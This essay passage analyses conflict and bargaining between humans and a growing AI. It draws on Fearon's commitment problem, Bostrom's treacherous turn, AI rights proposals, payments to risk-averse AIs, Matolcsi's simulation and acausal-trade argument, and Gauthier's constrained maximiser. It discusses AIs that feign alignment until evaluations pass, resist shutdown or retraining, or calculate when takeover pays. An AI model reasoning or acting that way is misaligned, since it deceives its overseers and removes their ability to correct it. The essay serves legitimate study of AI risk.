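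A also expects only 4 from the fight, so the two sides together lose 2. If they could bind themselves to divide every round equally, each would get 5, but A would have no reason to keep that promise after the first round. Giving B more bargaining power later doesn't solve the problem. Once A is strong, it expects 8 from a fight and would give up as much as 2 to avoid one. Even if B got all 2, waiting would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

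Neither side in this example misjudges the other's strength or motives. B doesn't expect A to attack it. In Fearon's words, the declining side "fears the peace it will have to accept". If p₁ is A's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance later and c the cost of fighting to B, Fearon shows that B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

With these numbers, the left side is 0.31 and the right side 0.01.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size, and a slow shift can prevent a war but still leave the weaker side with nothing. B would have waited if its chance of winning had fallen only to 44% in the next round. If it fell by five points a round until it reached 10%, the two sides would never fight. A would give B 0.85 of the first round, slightly less of each later one, and nothing from the ninth round on.

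Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to demand more. If humans gave money and computing power to an AI whose power was growing, it could likewise use them to demand more.

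The declining side could be humanity facing such an AI, an AI that expects its developer to replace it, or a country. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the commitment problem significantly increases the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

Fearon mentions that one solution is for the rising side to limit its new strength or give some of it away. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which gave the rivals less reason to attack.

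### Good behaviour while weak

In the example, B attacks because it knows what A will do once A is stronger. A rising party therefore gains by hiding its intentions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on humans once they can no longer stop it.

Suppose humans are in B's position and can't tell which of two kinds of AI they face. The first kind will divide every round equally and permanently, because it cares about them or because it keeps its word. The second will do so only until it is strong. Waiting is worth 5 to humans if they face the first kind and 0.5 if they face the second, while fighting now is worth 4. Waiting is therefore the better choice if they estimate the chance of facing the second kind at less than about 22%. The second kind can keep that estimate low by acting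 like the first.

Bostrom's case requires an AI whose goals conflict with those of humans and extend far enough into the future to make waiting worthwhile. The AI must also understand that humans would stop it if they knew its plans, and be able to hide them. It must expect to become strong enough that humans can't stop it before anyone changes its goals or replaces it. An AI that expected its developers to retrain it next month would have little reason to wait, and might act early and fail.

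Language models can at least produce this kind of reasoning. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic deliberately trained a version of its model Claude to have unwanted goals. The model reasoned that it should pretend to share its makers' goals until it had passed all its evaluations. Because Anthropic set out to create such a model, the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce one.

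### Contracts and property for AIs

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that present law pushes humans and capable AIs towards conflict. A company owns its AI and will want to switch it off or retrain it if its goals differ from the company's, so the AI has reason to resist. They give these payoffs as an illustration, with the AI's first:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
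|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't deter it, because it already expects humans to switch it off. The sanctions in Thompson's first case, such as fines, deter only an AI that has something to lose.

Humans could instead promise never to delete the AI while still making it work for them. If that gave the AI 1,500 and humans 3,500, the AI would do better to obey than to fight, and humans would do better than by leaving it alone. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI the 1,000 it would get by fighting and still keep the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Humans would also be tempted to break the promise, because whatever the AI got would come out of their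 share. If they expected the AI to become stronger, they would have another reason to crush it early.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If each deal has a payoff of 3 for each side and an attack has a payoff of 5,000, then 1,667 deals are worth more than an attack, and both sides have reason to keep trading.

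This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would only mean more deals were needed, but that isn't right for the game they describe. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, a deal worth 3 in every round is worth 30 in total, however long the trade lasts. The deals are worth the 5,000 that the AI could seize only if δ is at least 0.9994. The argument can still hold if the volume of trade is large enough, which is possible because an AI might make thousands of deals a day. With a δ of 0.9 a year, the AI would have to gain 500 a year from trade, or a tenth of what it could seize.

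Even then, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because an AI that expects humans to attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by trading, and humans face the same choice. Fearon thinks two states with only this problem could easily solve it by talking. Humans and an AI would find it harder if humans couldn't tell whether the AI valued trade as much as it claimed.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs that might defeat humans but would run a real risk by trying. They concede that the argument fails if humans have nothing left to offer. Like Restrepo, they think human work could keep its value if AIs are short of computing power, though not if AIs are short of energy, which people also need. An AI that expects to stop needing humans may stop cooperating before that happens, as in the model where A has a chance h of becoming independent after each round.

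The rights could also speed up the shift in power, because an AI that earns computing time becomes stronger with every deal. Salib and Goldstein think this danger is smaller than it looks, because trade also gives the AI more to lose. They would still deny AIs any right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their affairs private. Those limits address Fearon's problem by slowing the growth of the AI's power and making it easier to see, but humans can enforce them only while they are strong enough.

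Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Both findings suggest that trade can make people less willing to fight, but neither case involved a side that was about to become unbeatable.

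### One law for humans and AIs

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that humans should care less about sharing values with robots than about sharing laws with them. He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have little work to offer, so they need the inhabitants to respect property. If robots kept the peace with humans by the same law they used among themselves, humans could live well on what they owned.

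Barnett, who thinks AGI may push wages below subsistence, has made a similar argument. Societies don't seize the wealth of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would worry about being next. AIs also become obsolete as better ones replace them, so an AI that helped to rob humans might set a precedent for its successors to rob it.

Suppose an AI owns property worth 1,000 and would gain 5 as its share from robbing humans. If robbing humans raises the AI's own chance of being robbed by other AIs by one percentage point, it expects to lose 10 and leaves the humans alone. If the chance rises by only a tenth of a point, it expects to lose 1 and joins in. Hanson's argument therefore depends on how hard it would be for AIs to make an exception for humans without weakening the rule that protects their own property.

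It is hard to deny retirees the property rights everyone else has, because nearly everyone expects to grow old, many people have parents they love, and retirees can vote. No AI expects to become human, and "humans own nothing" is a simple rule that leaves every AI's property alone. The argument that human property would be protected is stronger if human and AI property are so thoroughly mixed that nobody can take one without damaging the other.

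According to a history of Portuguese trade that Salib and Goldstein quote, the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners who had lent to these merchants lost their money and became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. Robbing one group damaged the trade of others, as Hanson's argument implies. But the Inquisition took the assets while others bore much of the loss, so the damage didn't stop the seizures.

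### What a settlement would be worth

If war is wasteful, an AI that could defeat humanity might still prefer a settlement. Barnett thinks a settlement is more likely than war. He sees no good reason to expect that humans and AIs would fail to reach one because they were uncertain about each other's strength, couldn't make commitments, or were fighting over things that can't be divided.

Critics reply that the terms could be very poor. An AI won't give up more for peace than it would expect to lose in a war, counting both the damage and the risk of defeat. In the example, A would give up at most 2 out of 10 once it was strong. If it were certain to win and would lose only 0.001 by fighting, humans could get no more than 0.01% of the total.

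Barnett points out that 0.01% of the universe could make people far richer than they are now. But an AI that hasn't left Earth has only Earth to divide, and 0.01% of Earth's land is slightly more than the area of Montenegro. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, today's human population would need about 4% of the land.

The settlement would also have to last. As the AI grew stronger, it would lose less in a war and could demand new terms. Humans could try to keep its losses high with what Salib and Goldstein call a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI wanted if it took over. This could deter an AI that couldn't disable the system, but it would give a stronger AI a reason to prepare its attack more carefully. An accident could also destroy resources that humans needed.

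### Paying AIs that dislike risk

In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill discussed AIs that could try to take over but might fail. He supposed that the world economy is worth a quadrillion dollars and that an AI has a 50% chance of seizing it. If the AI values every dollar equally, humans would have to pay it $500 trillion not to try. If its chance were one in a billion billion, a tenth of a cent would be enough.

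MacAskill proposes training AIs to prefer a guaranteed modest sum to a gamble on a much larger one, as most people do, and then paying them. He thinks this preference is a large part of why rebellions are rare in rich democracies, where people have a lot to lose.

How much the AI must be paid not to attempt a takeover depends on how strongly it dislikes risk. The table shows the smallest payment it would accept if a failed takeover would leave it with $1 million.

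| How the AI values money | 50% chance of success | 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | $500 trillion | $990 trillion |
| Value rises with the square root of the amount | $250 trillion | $980 trillion |
| Every doubling counts equally | $32 billion | $813 trillion |

Mild risk aversion in the AI hardly makes the deal more affordable. Strong risk aversion makes it affordable when the AI has an even chance of winning, but stops helping once the AI is almost sure to win. MacAskill intends the proposal for the period before that point, so the payments only delay the problem unless something else restrains the AI later.

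The time could be valuable if humans also buy evidence of which AIs are *misaligned*, meaning that their goals differ from those their makers intended. MacAskill suggests, for example, offering an AI a million dollars if it can show that it is misaligned, and paying for evidence that other AIs are. Humans who got such evidence early could stop making those systems more powerful, so they wouldn't have to rely on a promise that an AI would later have reason to break.

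Here the AI is the weaker party. Once it has confessed, humans have what they wanted and could withhold what they promised or delete it. The AI can't sue them under present law, so the contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would make the offer more believable. The AI might also suspect a trick, since its developers control everything it sees and may have made the same offer thousands of times as a test. MacAskill thinks developers can solve much of both problems.

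His proposal also requires developers to make an AI risk-averse after failing to give it the goals they intended. That is possible if risk aversion is easier to teach than those goals, or if the two kinds of training fail for different reasons. If both fail, the AI would still prefer the gamble to the modest offers humans make it.

### The middle ground on the Great Lakes

*The Middle Ground* (1991), Richard White's history of the Great Lakes region from 1650 to 1815, describes a long accommodation between peoples whose power was unequal and changing. French colonists and the region's Algonquian-speaking peoples couldn't get what they wanted from each other by force. The French needed furs and military allies, while Native villages wanted trade goods, weapons and someone to mediate their quarrels.

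The French and the Algonquians handled killings by combining their customs. French law required the killer's execution, while Algonquian custom allowed an ally's relatives to make amends with gifts or a captive. In a common compromise, a village handed over the killer and the French governor then pardoned him. Each side often misunderstood the other's customs, but the practice that grew out of these misunderstandings worked for both.

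Britain conquered Canada in 1760, which left the Native peoples without a rival power to turn to. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back on gifts and gunpowder because he thought Britain was now strong enough to stop buying goodwill. In 1763 Native forces captured most of the smaller British forts in the region. The British then went back to giving gifts and mediating disputes because they had found that Amherst was wrong.

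Native peoples had no such success against the United States. An American army defeated a Native confederacy in 1794, and a treaty the next year took most of what is now Ohio but left Native peoples the land beyond a boundary line. Ohio's census population then grew from about 45,000 in 1800 to about 230,000 in 1810, and American officials pressed for more land. The Shawnee leader Tecumseh organised a new confederacy and fought beside the British in the War of 1812, which is roughly what Fearon's argument predicts for a declining side that still has an ally. Tecumseh died in battle in 1813, and the British made peace the following year. Americans no longer had to compromise, and White's middle ground ended.

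Trade, treaties and marriages between the two peoples had not been enough to preserve it. But the French had helped to create it and the Americans ended it, so the case doesn't show that a party will abandon its own long-standing habits once it becomes strong. The Americans also gained the power to take Native land at about the same time as they stopped needing Native hunters and allies, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

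## Simulations, aliens and other unseen parties that might reward mercy

Unlike Tecumseh's confederacy, humans facing an AI stronger than everyone on Earth would have no known ally, but the AI might still have to consider parties that neither side can observe. It might be in a simulation whose operators are testing it, or one day meet aliens. Some writers think it could even bargain with civilisations it will never meet.

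Even an AI with no concern for humans (λ = 0) could have a reason to spare them if it suspects that an unseen party is watching, because such a party can add to its exposure, r, or its need, n.

### A test the AI can't rule out

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the simulation argument to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Bostrom later called the idea "anthropic capture" in *Superintelligence*. Everything an AI has observed could have come from a simulation run by someone more powerful who wants to see what the AI does once it can take over. If whoever runs the simulation rewards AIs that spare humans, sparing them may be in an AI's own interest.

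Matolcsi turns this into a concrete offer. He imagines a future in which humans have built an *aligned* superintelligence, one with the goals they intended, and have settled a large part of the universe. They use a small share of their resources to simulate many civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations only have to fool an AI that has just become able to take over its world. If computers can't do that, he would use real planets under a false sky.

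When an AI takes over in one of these simulations, the operators watch it. To pass their test, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, without otherwise harming people. It must then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm people and will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that passes gets 10 planets in the real universe, and one that fails gets at best a server to run on.

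Now suppose humans fail, and a misaligned AI takes over the real Earth. It knows that a successful civilisation might run many such tests, so simulated AIs in its position may outnumber real ones. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it compares one planet lost if its world is real with 10 gained if it is being tested. If s is the chance of a test, it should spare humans when

10s > 1 − s

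which holds for any s above 1/11, or about 9%.

The AI has to bind itself early, because it would grow more confident that its world was real as it spread through space, and would then have no reason to make the promise. Few operators would simulate so much. Matolcsi therefore requires the AI to rewrite its code before it is smart enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, and he counts any attempt to investigate as a failure. In Fearon's model, war follows because the rising side can't bind itself. An AI that can edit its own goals might be able to bind itself, although Matolcsi notes that doing so reliably would mean solving much of the alignment problem.

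An AI that spares humanity may also give up far more than one planet. The fastest way to start settling the universe might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would leave it uninhabitable. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach. That is only one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, but it is vastly more than 10 planets. Aliens might claim more in the meantime, so Matolcsi puts the total loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million. He would raise the reward to one part in 10 million, which he thinks humans could easily spare. At those figures, the reward is again ten times the loss, so the AI again needs an s of about 9%.

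The AI also has to guess what the simulation's operators want. A paperclip-making AI that had conquered its own universe could run simulations too, and reward AIs for making paperclips. Matolcsi replies that humans could offer more, because an AI that values every planet equally would never give up 10 planets to gain one. He published his essay partly so that a future AI could learn from it what some humans would reward.

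A commenter asked whether humans should be kinder to crows, in case the descendants of crows are simulating us. Matolcsi answered that no crow ever hoped for such a bargain, whereas some of the humans running his simulations would remember being afraid for their families. He thinks he is probably in a simulation, but tentatively concludes that this shouldn't change what he does, because he has no clear idea what its operators want. An AI less sure than he is about who would be simulating it could reach the same conclusion.

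### Trade without contact

Matolcsi regards his scheme as a form of *acausal trade*, an exchange between parties that can't communicate or affect each other but can predict each other's actions. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms, and each has a perfect simulation of the other's mind. A adopts the policy of cooperating only with someone who has the same policy. B learns from its simulation that A will defect unless B adopts the policy too. If B does, both cooperate and each gets 3, instead of the 1 each would get if both defected.

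The parties could be in different universes. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world keeps splitting into branches in which chance events turn out differently. Humans might align their AI in some branches and lose to a misaligned one in others. The winning humans could use some of their planets for whatever the AI in a losing branch wants, and that AI could leave Earth alone because it predicts that the humans will do this only for an AI that spares Earth. Both sides gain because they value planets differently. An AI that wants paperclips values its last planet as much as its first, while humans with billions of planets might give up ten to save everyone on another Earth.

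Simulations are not essential to this version. Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on Matolcsi's essay, doubted that running more of them would help anyway, since an AI that won could run its own simulations to cancel them out. What counts is how often humans win and how much they pay. If they win in a share w of worlds, the AI does better by sparing them when

w × payment > (1 − w) × cost of sparing them

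### How often humans would have to win

Nate Soares argued in an earlier essay that clever decision theory would not save humans from a misaligned AI. In the comments on Matolcsi's essay, he objected that w, the share of branches in which humanity succeeds, could be minute. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance may be unsure what situation we are in, so the estimate doesn't imply success in 20% of branches. Similarly, a doctor who can't tell which of two illnesses a patient has may put the chance of recovery at 50%, even if one illness kills everybody and the other nobody. If our situation is like the fatal illness, humanity survives in hardly any branches. Soares calculated that if success required 75 lucky coin tosses, making w about 1 in 4 × 10²², the survivors could barely secure one star for humans in the losing branches, even if they gave up everything they had.

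The table shows the smallest payment that satisfies the formula. In the last column, the loss from a year's delay is one part in 100 million.

| Share of worlds in which humans win | If sparing humans costs one star | If sparing humans costs a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 4 stars | 4 parts in 100 million of the reachable universe |
| 1 in a million | a million stars | 1% of it |
| 1 in a billion | a billion stars | ten times all of it |
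| 1 in 4 × 10²² | everything in reach, or more | far more than everything |

A trade for one star could therefore survive very poor odds, but a trade that costs the AI a year could not.

Matolcsi thinks the winners could come from a branch that split from ours 200 years ago, as long as its people would make a similar offer. Soares agreed that an earlier split helps, because different people would have been born. But he pointed out that it would also give the winners a larger number of doomed civilisations to choose from, and less reason to favour ours.

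Matolcsi and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also pressed Soares on his own career. Chance decides whether a researcher falls ill and loses a week's work. If a week of that work can improve humanity's odds by even one part in a trillion, then a few lucky events must raise w far more than Soares's number allows. Soares answered that he works for the sake of the possible worlds that aren't doomed. That is a good reason to do the work, but it doesn't settle whether our world is doomed, and so how much the trade could offer.

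Soares also objected that the winners wouldn't know what to offer, since some misaligned AIs would want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replied that the winners could simulate the creation of many such AIs and divide what they offer among the AIs' goals in proportion to how often each goal turned up. The two later discussed a bet in private, and Soares conceded that the winners could represent the real AIs well enough for a trade to work.

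### Whether the winners would pay

The winners might have better uses for their planets. Soares guessed that one big universe is worth more than two small ones, just as two people have more fun in one room than in two. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, wasn't sure he would rather save a doomed Earth than rebuild it in a universe humans already controlled. Anyone who only wants to maximize welfare would refuse to give up ten planets to save one.

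Matolcsi accepts this but doesn't need everyone to agree. If the people alive today divided the reachable universe equally, 80 of them would together own one part in 100 million of it, enough to make up for what the AI would lose from a year's delay. More people would have to contribute to leave the AI better off and to account for the branches in which humans lose.

A harder problem is that people would contribute only after they had already survived. Matolcsi has promised to contribute if he lives to see that future and no serious objection emerges. Wei Dai, another commenter on the essay, compared this to a child vowing to spend all his money on comic books and action figures when he grows up. Matolcsi thinks an adult would usually keep such a vow if it cost him only a hundred-millionth of his money. Dai replied that even this share could matter to people who have a use for every planet.

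Those who kept the promise would mostly be helping strangers in a world they could never see. The scheme can work even if the AI doesn't care about humans, but only if somebody powerful cares about humans or about keeping promises.

Greenblatt and others suggested a more self-interested basis for rescue, a kind of insurance in which civilisations that don't yet know whether they will align their AI could all resolve to rescue the ones that fail. Soares thought that failures would be correlated, so the insurance would require large contributions, like fire insurance in a town where all the houses burn together. Civilisations that succeed would also learn that they no longer need the insurance before they have to help anyone else.

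### Aliens as buyers and judges

Soares thinks that a sale to aliens within our own universe is more likely to decide what happens to us than these distant bargains. An AI could scan people's brains, store the scans and later sell them to aliens who wanted to revive the people. It would have to think that it might meet such aliens, and that they would pay more than the scans cost to make and keep. Storing the scans would presumably take few of a superintelligence's resources, so even a small chance of a sale could be enough.

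But a trade in scans doesn't protect living people, because the AI could scan them and then kill them. To save them, buyers would have to pay extra for humans who had stayed alive, and the extra would have to make up for the delay to the AI's plans. The buyers might also have unpleasant plans for what they bought. Soares expects the result to be strange rather than nice, because few of the bidders would be friendly to humans.

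He argues that Matolcsi's scheme amounts to such a sale. The operators could show themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star and give the makers another, instead of hiding and giving the AI two stars for leaving its makers one. Matolcsi still sees a use for hidden tests, because they could influence an AI that had no friendly aliens within reach.

Aliens could also treat the AI's record as evidence of how it would treat them, much as one AI might judge another, but this would matter to the AI only if it cared about a very distant meeting. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light-years away, since otherwise they would probably have conquered Earth already. If both sides spread at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after 50 million years at the earliest. Even with a δ of 0.9999999 a year, a reward that far off is worth only 0.7% of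 the same reward today. The AI would also have 50 million years to forge its history. Aliens able to read its mind could detect the forgery, but they would also have less need for the history.

### Choices as evidence

The AI's own choice might also be evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will do. Whether this should affect its decision depends on a dispute between evidential and causal decision theory, which Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that gives the best prospects, assuming one performs it. Causal decision theory does the same but holds fixed whatever the agent can't control.

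Suppose A plays the prisoner's dilemma once against B, who reasons so similarly that B will make the same choice as A with probability p. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Under causal decision theory, A should defect, because A can't change what B does. Under evidential decision theory, A's choice counts as evidence of B's, so cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5(1 − p) + p. A should therefore cooperate if p is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

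*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* extends this reasoning to a universe big enough to contain many agents like A. A powerful AI that spared humans would have evidence that similar AIs elsewhere were sparing their own makers. This could be bad news for an AI that wants paperclips, because if a thousand similar AIs each leave a planet alone, a thousand planets' worth of paperclips are lost.

The AI gains only if its mercy is evidence of a broader practice in which powerful agents with different goals each give up a little for the others' goals. Some of them would make paperclips for it. Humans would benefit if enough of those agents shared human goals, so this argument also relies on successful civilisations somewhere, or on aliens who want much the same things as humans. An AI that follows causal decision theory would have no reason to take part.

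Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to humans. He argues that if we resolve now to spend resources on rescuing others, that is evidence that luckier civilisations will do the same for us, so our decision is partly responsible for saving us. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were that big and strong. The child may be right, but he deserves almost none of the credit for the rescue.

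### One planet at most

According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a superintelligence would have no reason to spend "a substantial fraction of the universe" on humans. Matolcsi's main proposal would require much less, since humans would keep only Earth and the AI would take everything else. He says this would still be a huge tragedy for anyone who thinks value grows with resources. Bushnaq thinks humans could expect a share roughly proportional to their chance of winning, but sees no reason why that share should keep them alive for a billion years rather than one.

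Many people might die even if the offer worked. Matolcsi would reduce the reward for each person killed, and would give 2 planets instead of 10 to an AI that left only some humans alive. But a slightly better chance of winning the universe is worth far more than 10 planets. He expects that an AI rushing to take over would use nuclear weapons on the United States if that helped, though it would probably leave Papua New Guinea alone. He presents his argument only as a strong case against putting the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80%.

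None of these reasons involves concern for humans. Their welfare matters to the AI only as far as an operator, buyer or trading partner rewards the AI for protecting it. If, before binding itself, the AI became sure that no such party existed, it would have no reason left to spare them. It would also freeze humans instead of leaving them free if the operators of a simulation wanted that.

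## How self-interest can produce agents who do not calculate

Humans would be safer with an AI that did not calculate each time whether kindness served its interests. Self-interest can produce such agents, because people who always calculate make poor partners and others may refuse to deal with them. Whether this helps the weak depends on whether the resulting restraint extends to beings who could never do anything for the agent in return, and whether an agent clever enough to see where its restraint came from would keep it.

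### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to derive morality from self-interest alone. Gauthier compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever gets him the most in each situation, so he defects in every one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates when she expects the other player to cooperate too, and defects otherwise. She gives up the chance to cheat cooperators, but people who can tell what she is like will cooperate with her.

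Gauthier sets the payoffs at 1 for cheating a cooperator, u″ for mutual cooperation, u′ for mutual defection and 0 for the player who gets cheated. The comparison also needs three probabilities:

- r is the chance that a randomly chosen person is a constrained maximiser;
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate;
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser takes a straightforward one for her own kind while he sees what she is, so that he can cheat her.

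In every other case both players defect and get u′. A constrained maximiser gains u″ − u′ when she and another recognise each other, and loses u′ when someone cheats her, so on average she gets

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u′ whenever he cheats a constrained one, which gives him u′ + rq(1 − u′). Her average is higher when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]

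With u″ at 2/3, u′ at 1/3 and r at 1/2, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3, so constrained maximisers must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled by a cheat. The ratio must exceed 11 if only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, and 101 if only one in a hundred is. The disposition is therefore advantageous where it is already common or easy to recognise.

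Critics object that a disposition can be useful to have even though some of the acts it leads to are irrational. When a constrained maximiser is sure the other person will cooperate, she would still get more by cheating. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier holds that once someone has rationally acquired the disposition, it is also rational to act on it towards people who share it. The objection matters in practice for an agent that can rewrite its own dispositions, because its best plan is to be a constrained maximiser while others are inspecting it and a straightforward maximiser afterwards. It would stay constrained only if others would notice the change or if it had made the change impossible.

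Greater power undermines the disposition even without such tricks. Suppose the stronger party's payoff without cooperation rises while u″ stays at 2/3 and r at 1/2.

| Stronger party's payoff without cooperation (u′) | Ratio p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 15 |
| 2/3 | no ratio is enough |

In the last row, a constrained maximiser has nothing to gain from other constrained maximisers, so her disposition only exposes her to cheats. The same was true in repeated play when the stronger party could do as well alone.

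### The people the bargain leaves out

Gauthier acknowledged that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He also said that among unequals one party may benefit most by coercing the other, and that on his theory it would have no reason to refrain. Hume had expected humane feeling to restrain our treatment of the weaker creatures he imagined. Gauthier's bargainers lack that motive because he assumes they take no interest in one another's interests.

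Gauthier does offer the weak something when the strong want their willing cooperation. In one of his stories, masters free their slaves, hoping they will keep serving voluntarily and save everyone the cost of whips and guards. The freed slaves have no reason to keep to terms they accepted only under force. Gauthier concludes that a bargain people will keep voluntarily must start from what each would have had without coercion. But this gives the masters a reason to offer fair terms only if they need willing servants, and masters with machines could do without the slaves' service and consent.

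The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects to the exclusion itself in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She argues that social contract theories fail to separate the question of who chooses a society's principles from the question of whom the principles are for. Someone with a severe mental disability may be unable to bargain or to add to what others produce, but can still be treated unjustly. Nussbaum thinks such a person's claims are a matter of basic justice, which a theory shouldn't postpone or leave to charity. She bases her own theory on what each creature needs for a dignified life, and assumes that people can want to live justly with others whether or not it benefits them.

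This is a strong criticism of Gauthier's account of justice, but it gives an indifferent agent no reason to behave differently, because Nussbaum includes the weak in her theory by assuming that the strong already care about justice. Gauthier could reply that he was asking what reason requires of people who don't.

In *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011), Peter Vanderschraaf argues that a society based on mutual advantage need not limit its benefits to those who contribute. His argument doesn't assume that people are concerned for others. Able members can follow a rule that requires them to support the vulnerable as well as each other, and can stop cooperating with anyone who breaks it.

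Suppose each able member gets 3 a round from dealing with the others and contributes 1 to the vulnerable, and that the others permanently exclude anyone who stops contributing. A member who contributes nets 2 every round, while one who refuses gets 3 once and nothing afterwards, so members do at least as well by contributing if their discount factor δ is at least 1/3. Members need not be very patient, and the vulnerable never have to do anything in return.

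This shows that self-interested people can support those who will never repay them, but not that they will. A rule that ignores the vulnerable is just as stable and leaves every able member with 3 a round instead of 2, so the able members would all gain if they could agree to switch to it. The support also depends on the able members needing each other, and a single party stronger than all the rest has no equals to exclude it.

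### Emotions that others can see

A constrained maximiser still thinks about whether the other player will cooperate. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that being moved by feeling instead can serve a person's own interests. He imagines a cook and a manager who could profit by opening a restaurant together. The cook could take bribes from suppliers and the manager could steal from the till, each without the other finding out. Two purely selfish people would foresee this and never open the restaurant. Two people who would feel too guilty to cheat could open it and prosper, provided each could tell that the other was honest.

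Someone who feels guilt only when it benefits them would not be worth trusting, so the feeling has to be genuine, and other people have to be able to detect it. Frank points to signs such as blushing and tone of voice, which are hard to control. In an experiment published in 1993, he, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can read one another this way. Strangers talked for half an hour, then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and predicted each other's choices. About a quarter of all players defected, compared with more than half of those predicted to defect. People were therefore much better than chance at spotting defectors, though often wrong.

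Whether people can see each other's preferences also matters in formal models. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) modeled people who act on their preferences while evolution rewards only their material payoffs. They proved that when people can see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient. When nobody can see them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

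The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 show why. Suppose everyone defects, and a few newcomers arrive who like cooperating with their own kind but with nobody else. If preferences are visible, newcomers get 3 from each other and 1 from everyone else. The natives always get 1, so the newcomers spread. If preferences are invisible, newcomers can't recognize each other. Those who cooperate anyway will nearly always be paired with natives, who defect and leave them with 0.

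Dekel and colleagues also found that a tiny chance of seeing the other's preferences perfectly can be enough to destabilize an inefficient equilibrium, because newcomers who cooperate only when they are certain of those preferences lose nothing by it. Pardo (2017) qualifies this result in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showing that if what people see is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium remains stable, however often they see it. Occasional clear information about someone's motives therefore does more for cooperation than constant vague information.

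In the example, a liking for cooperators of one's own kind spreads, but it doesn't help anyone who can't play. The emotions Frank describes might extend to such people, because they are less selective. He thinks an honest person will tip at a restaurant in a city she will never visit again, because she can't turn her feelings off when they stop benefiting her. Sympathy may likewise respond to signs of distress whether or not the sufferer could return the favour. But such indiscriminate sympathy puts her at a disadvantage, and a more selective kind would work just as well if partners cared only about how she treated people like themselves.

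Cleverness threatens this route most directly, because a clever agent may be able to fake the signs of honesty. Someone who could blush at will could get a partner for the restaurant and still steal from the till. An AI's friendly words are even weaker evidence of its motives than a blush is of guilt, so its partners would need some other way to see what it wants.

### Cooperating without looking

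Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak's *Cooperate without looking* (2015) replaces the visible emotion with a visible way of deciding. Colleagues who agree at once to proofread a paper impress us more than those who first ask how long it is, because asking suggests that they would have refused a longer one.

Their model is a repeated game. In each round, A receives a sealed envelope containing the size of A's temptation to defect, which is low with probability p and high otherwise. (This p is unrelated to Gauthier's.) A chooses whether to open the envelope, then cooperates or defects. B sees whether A looked and what A did, then decides whether to continue. If B continues, there is another round with probability w, which serves as a discount factor.

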